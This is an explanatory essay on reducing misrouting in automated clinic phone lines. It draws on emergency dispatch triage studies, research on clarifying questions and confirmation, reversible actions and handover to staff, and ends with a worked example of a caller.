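Choosing the wrong script matters less if both scripts treat the same danger signs in the same way, as the Manchester Triage System's flowcharts do. *Validity of the Manchester Triage System in emergency care* distinguishes general signs, which appear throughout the charts, from specific signs, which apply to a small group of complaints. A nurse who wrongly picks "Unwell adult" over "Headache" can still record that the patient is barely conscious, but may miss a sign that only the headache chart lists. In the three hospitals studied, the most common general signs, which concern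 consciousness and temperature, accounted for only 3.2% of adult patients.

Among the Brazilian nurses who rated written cases, the number of charts a nurse chose correctly explained 23% of the variation in the number of correct signs. This figure compares nurses with one another, not right charts with wrong ones, so it is not enough to show that the system is safe whichever chart a nurse uses, as Souza and colleagues conclude. The nurses also gave too low a rating to 27% of the cases that belonged at the second-highest urgency level.

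The US-developed dispatch system has a similar overlap. *Quality Considerations* (Schultz, 2025) describes a caller who lists several heart problems and mentions chest discomfort in passing. The dispatcher should choose the chest pain protocol but picks the one for heart problems. The first four codes at the second-highest severity level are identical in both, so the patient may well get the same response. The fifth code differs, and on the chest pain protocol it covers a history of heart attack or angina, which applies to 14% of that protocol's calls. Some of those patients might get a lower code on the heart problems protocol.

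In *Navigating ED-Q Review*, Schultz and Shiner call this overlap intentional and list other overlapping pairs, such as falls and traumatic injuries. Both articles appeared in the journal of the organisation that certifies the system's users, and neither reports patient outcomes.

Two protocols can lead to the same response level but give the caller different help. Brett Patterson, who advises dispatchers on these protocols, gives the example of a 12-year-old who has eaten peanuts and is struggling to breathe. The breathing protocol would address the breathing, but the dispatcher would miss important questions and instructions about the allergic reaction.

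Overlap makes every script longer, and a badly written danger rule will be wrong in every script that shares it.

### Danger questions on every call

A system can also check for danger before it chooses a script. In much of England, ambulance call handlers first ask whether the patient is awake and breathing, and whether the breathing is noisy. If the patient is not breathing, or is unconscious with noisy breathing, an ambulance leaves at once. The handler asks what happened only after these questions, then picks a broad description. Choking or drowning also triggers an immediate response. NHS England (2019) requires every ambulance trust to use these questions or seek approval for a variation.

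NHS England's (2017) evaluation of the scheme found that this opening stage identified 58.8% of 35,354 top-priority calls across four services. The rate was about 75% in the West Midlands but 45 to 48% in the other three, partly because calls passed on from the 111 line often arrived without a description. Sending ambulances automatically for four more descriptions, including fitting and breathing problems, would have raised the overall rate to 85.9%. These figures compare the opening stage with the final triage decision, so they don't show how many patients in real danger both stages missed.

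Widening the check has a steep cost, as the same evaluation's figures for cardiac arrest show.

| Description after the opening questions | Calls | Cardiac arrests | Calls per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate top priority | 20,622 | 3,353 | 6 |
| Unconscious, but not top priority | 32,425 | 419 | 77 |
| Breathing problems | 91,136 | 240 | 380 |
| All calls | 845,350 | 4,913 | 172 |

Calls about breathing problems were less likely than the average call to involve a cardiac arrest, so sending an ambulance immediately to all of them makes sense only if it helps enough patients with other conditions.

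When London's ambulance service added the questions in 2017, early identification of suspected cardiac arrests rose from 45% to 75%, and the average time to identify one fell from 65 to 35 seconds. This comparison had no control group. An earlier comparison with control services found that pilot services took about 12 seconds longer to assign an ambulance to top-priority calls. The pilot services had also given handlers more time to assess other calls, so the questions may not explain the whole delay.

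Callers may also answer badly because they are waiting to explain why they rang. *A conversation analytical study of call openings in Emergency Medical Service calls* (Kirby, Voss and colleagues, 2024) examined 38 calls about patients who later went into cardiac arrest. In half of them, the caller tried to give the reason for the call during the opening questions. One caller, asked if the patient was breathing normally, said yes and began to describe a week of illness and a fall. The call-taker moved on to the next question, and the script might never have returned to breathing. The researchers chose some of the calls because the triage may have been poor, so the problem could be less common overall.

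A phone line could avoid this clash by letting the caller speak first and asking about danger afterwards. *Predictors of recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest* describes that order in a version of the US-developed system, where the call-taker asks what happened and then whether the patient is conscious and breathing. If both answers are no, the call goes straight to the cardiac arrest code, whatever the caller said first. *Evaluation of an algorithm for estimating a patient's life threat risk* (Ohshige, Kawakami and colleagues, 2009) reports a study in Yokohama of a broader check, which uses consciousness, breathing, ability to walk, position and complexion. A formula estimates the risk to the patient's life from the answers, and any risk above 10% puts the patient in the top category.

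A clinic can estimate whether a danger question is worth asking. The invented phone line from earlier misroutes 20 emergencies in 100,000 calls, at 1,000 units of harm each. Suppose the question catches 12 of them, which prevents 12,000 units of harm. If it also sets off false alarms for 1% of callers, at 5 units each, that adds about 5,000 units. The net gain is about 7,000 units, or 0.07 per call, so the question is worth asking if it inconveniences the average caller less than 7% as much as ringing back would.

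### Questions that reveal a wrong script

A script's questions may show that it is the wrong one. *Keep Your Questions Straight* (Fraizer, 2021) quotes a manager at Priority Dispatch Corporation who says dispatchers who choose the wrong police protocol will know early, because the questions will not make sense. They can then switch to the right protocol, and the software takes them to the correct question in its sequence. The article gives no figures on how often dispatchers notice.

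Software can also switch protocols automatically. The catch-all protocol for a sick person includes a question about pain, and an answer of chest pain moves the call to another protocol. This depends on extracting the caller's answer correctly. Schultz explains that if the caller reports chest pain and the dispatcher doesn't select it, the switch never happens, and a reviewer cannot tell what the final code should have been.

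A phone line can copy this by starting each script with a question that checks for the most dangerous wrong route into it. The prescription script could open with "Has anything changed in how you feel since your last order?" A caller who reports a new symptom would then go to the symptom script.

Switching scripts is less tiresome if callers don't have to repeat themselves. *A Multimodal GUI Architecture for Interfacing with LLM-Based Conversational Assistants* (2025) describes a banking assistant that lets users correct part of a request. If a user asks to send 40 euros to Robert and the system hears "Robin", the user can reply "No to Robert", and the assistant changes the name and keeps the amount. It also has to recognise when "Also transfer 50 to Mary" starts a new transfer. When a caller moves to a different script, permissions should not carry over, and designers have to decide which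 answers keep their meaning. A date of birth does, but "since Monday" could be when the tablets ran out or when the dizziness began.

### Asking the caller

A system can ask a clarifying question before it commits to a route. Patterson's example is a man who says his wife has just fallen in the kitchen, which suggests an injury. When asked again exactly what happened, he says that he was in another room when he heard her fall and that she isn't responding, which suggests a cardiac arrest. Patterson considers a wrong choice far worse than losing a few seconds. An automated line can draw the options for such a question from the sets of plausible intents that conformal prediction produces.

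If only a few words are in doubt, the system can ask the speaker to repeat just those. Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026), in *Ask, Don't Guess*, built a detector for transcription errors that a clearer recording would probably prevent. Their system quotes the words on either side of the error and asks the speaker to repeat what came between them. This reduced word errors by up to 24% in recordings of meetings and dinner parties. It would help less when the recogniser struggles with the speaker's accent, because the repetition could fail in the same way.

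After the system guesses what the user wants, it can confirm the guess explicitly ("You want a repeat prescription, is that right?") or implicitly, by including it in the next question ("For your repeat prescription, which medicine do you need?"). *Requesting confirmation*, a guide for developers from the speech software company Nuance, warns that needless confirmation can double the length of a conversation. It recommends confirming a group of related items together.

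Users don't reliably correct a wrong guess. In the Alexa homes, they tried to recover from 65% of errors. Mahmood and colleagues found 238 separate problems in which users retried at least once. The first retry solved 107 of them (45%). Users gave up after that retry in 43 and kept trying in the other 88.

Clarifying questions can even make people less careful. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock that someone could install within a week. Half answered two questions about their preferences before the assistant replied. Two of every three replies broke a stated requirement, for example by proposing installation in two weeks. People who had answered questions accepted 52% of these faulty replies unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group, and spent 55 seconds reading each reply, compared with 81. They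 were most trusting when the fault concerned a topic the assistant had asked about. On a phone line, "Which tablets do you need?" might convince a caller that the system has understood why she rang. But the researchers planted the same number of faults in both groups, so the experiment did not measure the main benefit of clarifying questions, which is that they can prevent faults.

People who approve software agents' actions can stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. In a test with 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% stopped a clearly dangerous command. The share who did so was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was presenting an automatic alternative, but smaller studies also find inattention. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 users said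 they chose "Always Allow" simply to get rid of the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes the problem to the prompts' content as well as their number, since they often show a command but not its effect.

A caller would hear one or two questions rather than fifty, and would probably pay more attention to them. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of plans, which suggests that people object when asked about something substantial, though a plan also contains more to object to. A phone line could therefore ask "Are you calling about how you feel, or only to order tablets?", which callers can't answer with an automatic yes.

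Extra questions also make some callers hang up. Let $p$ be the chance that the route is wrong, $s$ the share of wrong routes that the question corrects, and $C$ the harm of a wrong route. If the question costs each caller $c$, and a share $a$ of callers give up and suffer harm $D$, it is worth asking when

$$p\,s\,C > c + a\,D$$

If 2% of calls are routed wrongly and each wrong route does 50 units of harm, a question that corrects 60% of these errors prevents 0.6 units of harm per call. If the question does 0.1 units of harm to each caller and makes 1% of callers give up, at 20 units each, it does 0.3 units of harm per call. The question is therefore worth asking, but it would do as much harm as it prevents if inattentive answers reduced the corrections to 30%.

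The timing of checks also matters. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised software agents and repaired their mistakes. Checks during the task, timed to balance interruptions against work that might need redoing, reduced completion time by 13.5% compared with one check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. A phone line should likewise settle a doubtful route before it asks the script's other questions.

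The system also has to interpret the user's answer. In *Constructing Accurate Beliefs in Spoken Dialog Systems*, Bohus and Rudnicky (2005) used the answer to adjust the system's confidence in what it had heard, which worked significantly better than the usual fixed rules. With this method, a system could ask another question after a hesitant "yes, but".

### Strict fields and reversible actions

A typed field accepts only certain values, such as a date in the past or a medicine on the caller's record. If the front-end enters "feeling odd" as a medicine, the field rejects it, and the system can treat the rejection as a sign of a wrong route. This check takes little work, but it catches a wrong route only when the route produces an invalid value. If a caller with a tight chest is wrongly routed to order his tablets, the order would pass because the tablets are on his record. Strict fields can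 also reject true answers, such as a medicine that a hospital prescribed yesterday.

Designers can let the system act on a likely guess when the action is easy to reverse. *Say It or Grab It?* (2026) describes a mixed-reality system that changes its display when its confidence is above 80%, tells the user what it understood, and offers an undo command. When its confidence is low, it asks first, and when a request is out of scope, it changes nothing. Under the voice-agent benchmark *EVA-Bench*, an agent should clear up ambiguity before an action that changes records or can't be reversed, but not before a simple lookup unless the lookup fails. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests reserving stronger warnings for actions that are hard to undo, which would also reduce the number of prompts people ignore.

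On the clinic line, the system could hold a prescription order for an hour so that the caller or a pharmacist can cancel it. This limits the harm from a wrong action but not from a failure to act. If a caller having a heart attack is routed to the prescription script, cancelling the tablets doesn't recover the lost time. Making actions reversible therefore works better for billing and bookings than for emergencies.

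### Handing over to a person

A person can take over when the system is unsure or the caller asks. *Validation of NEWS2 as a triage tool for ambulance transport requests* describes emergency call centres where a form suggests an urgency code for patients whom a health professional has already assessed. The operator and caller can adjust the code, and an operator who is unsure can consult a colleague with emergency training or transfer the call to them.

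Handing a call to a person only when the caller asks misses callers who don't realise anything is wrong. *‘Every day was a learning curve’*, a study of UK ambulance services, mentions a check that doesn't rely on the caller. A paramedic, nurse or doctor may review waiting calls that were classed as low priority, and then phone the patient or suggest a different response. A clinic could have a nurse review prescription calls in which the caller also mentioned a symptom.

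Escalating every doubtful case can overwhelm the staff who handle them. In *Accuracy of emergency medical service telephone triage of need for an ambulance*, a study of suspected COVID-19, the service sent ambulances to 84% of 12,653 patients. This reached 95% of those who later died or needed organ support, but they made up only one in eight of the patients who got an ambulance. Some of the other journeys were still useful, since hospitals admitted about half of the patients. But a clinic that transferred 84% of its calls would gain little from an automated line, and long queues would delay the callers who most needed a person. Callers who report a danger sign should therefore skip the general queue and go straight to emergency help.

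The triage studies found that people also choose wrong protocols. Patterson describes dispatchers who pick a protocol as soon as they hear a key word, as a poor router might. Even expert reviewers, Patterson says, disagree about the right choice. A receptionist who sees only the label "repeat prescription" will probably continue on that route. The system should also pass on the caller's own words, and the receptionist should ask the danger questions again if the answers were unclear.

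### One request, with and without these measures

Suppose a woman rings the clinic and says, "I feel odd and need my repeat prescription." The router gives repeat prescriptions the highest score, but she has felt light-headed since her doctor raised the dose of her blood pressure tablets.

| Stage | Without the measures | With the measures |
|---|---|---|
| After she speaks | The prescription script starts | The system asks about chest pain, breathing, weakness and speech, and she reports none |
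| First question in the script | "Which medicine do you need?" | "Has anything changed in how you feel since your last order?" She mentions the light-headedness and the new dose |
| Route | Stays in prescriptions | Moves to the symptom script and keeps her name and date of birth |
| Order | Goes to the pharmacy at once | Waits for a nurse to approve it |
| End of the call | The log shows a completed order | A nurse receives her original words and rings her the same day |

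If she has chest pain and says so, the danger question sends her to emergency help before the choice of script matters. If she is having a stroke and hasn't noticed that her speech is slurred, she may answer no to every question and insist that she only wants her tablets. Several safeguards would then fail together because they all rely on her account. The remaining protection is a nurse who sees the words "I feel odd" and calls her back, perhaps too late for the best treatment.

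With this protection, callers who only want tablets have to answer two extra questions on every order. The clinic also has to pay for the nurse's time, including calls to people whose symptoms have a harmless cause, such as a skipped breakfast.
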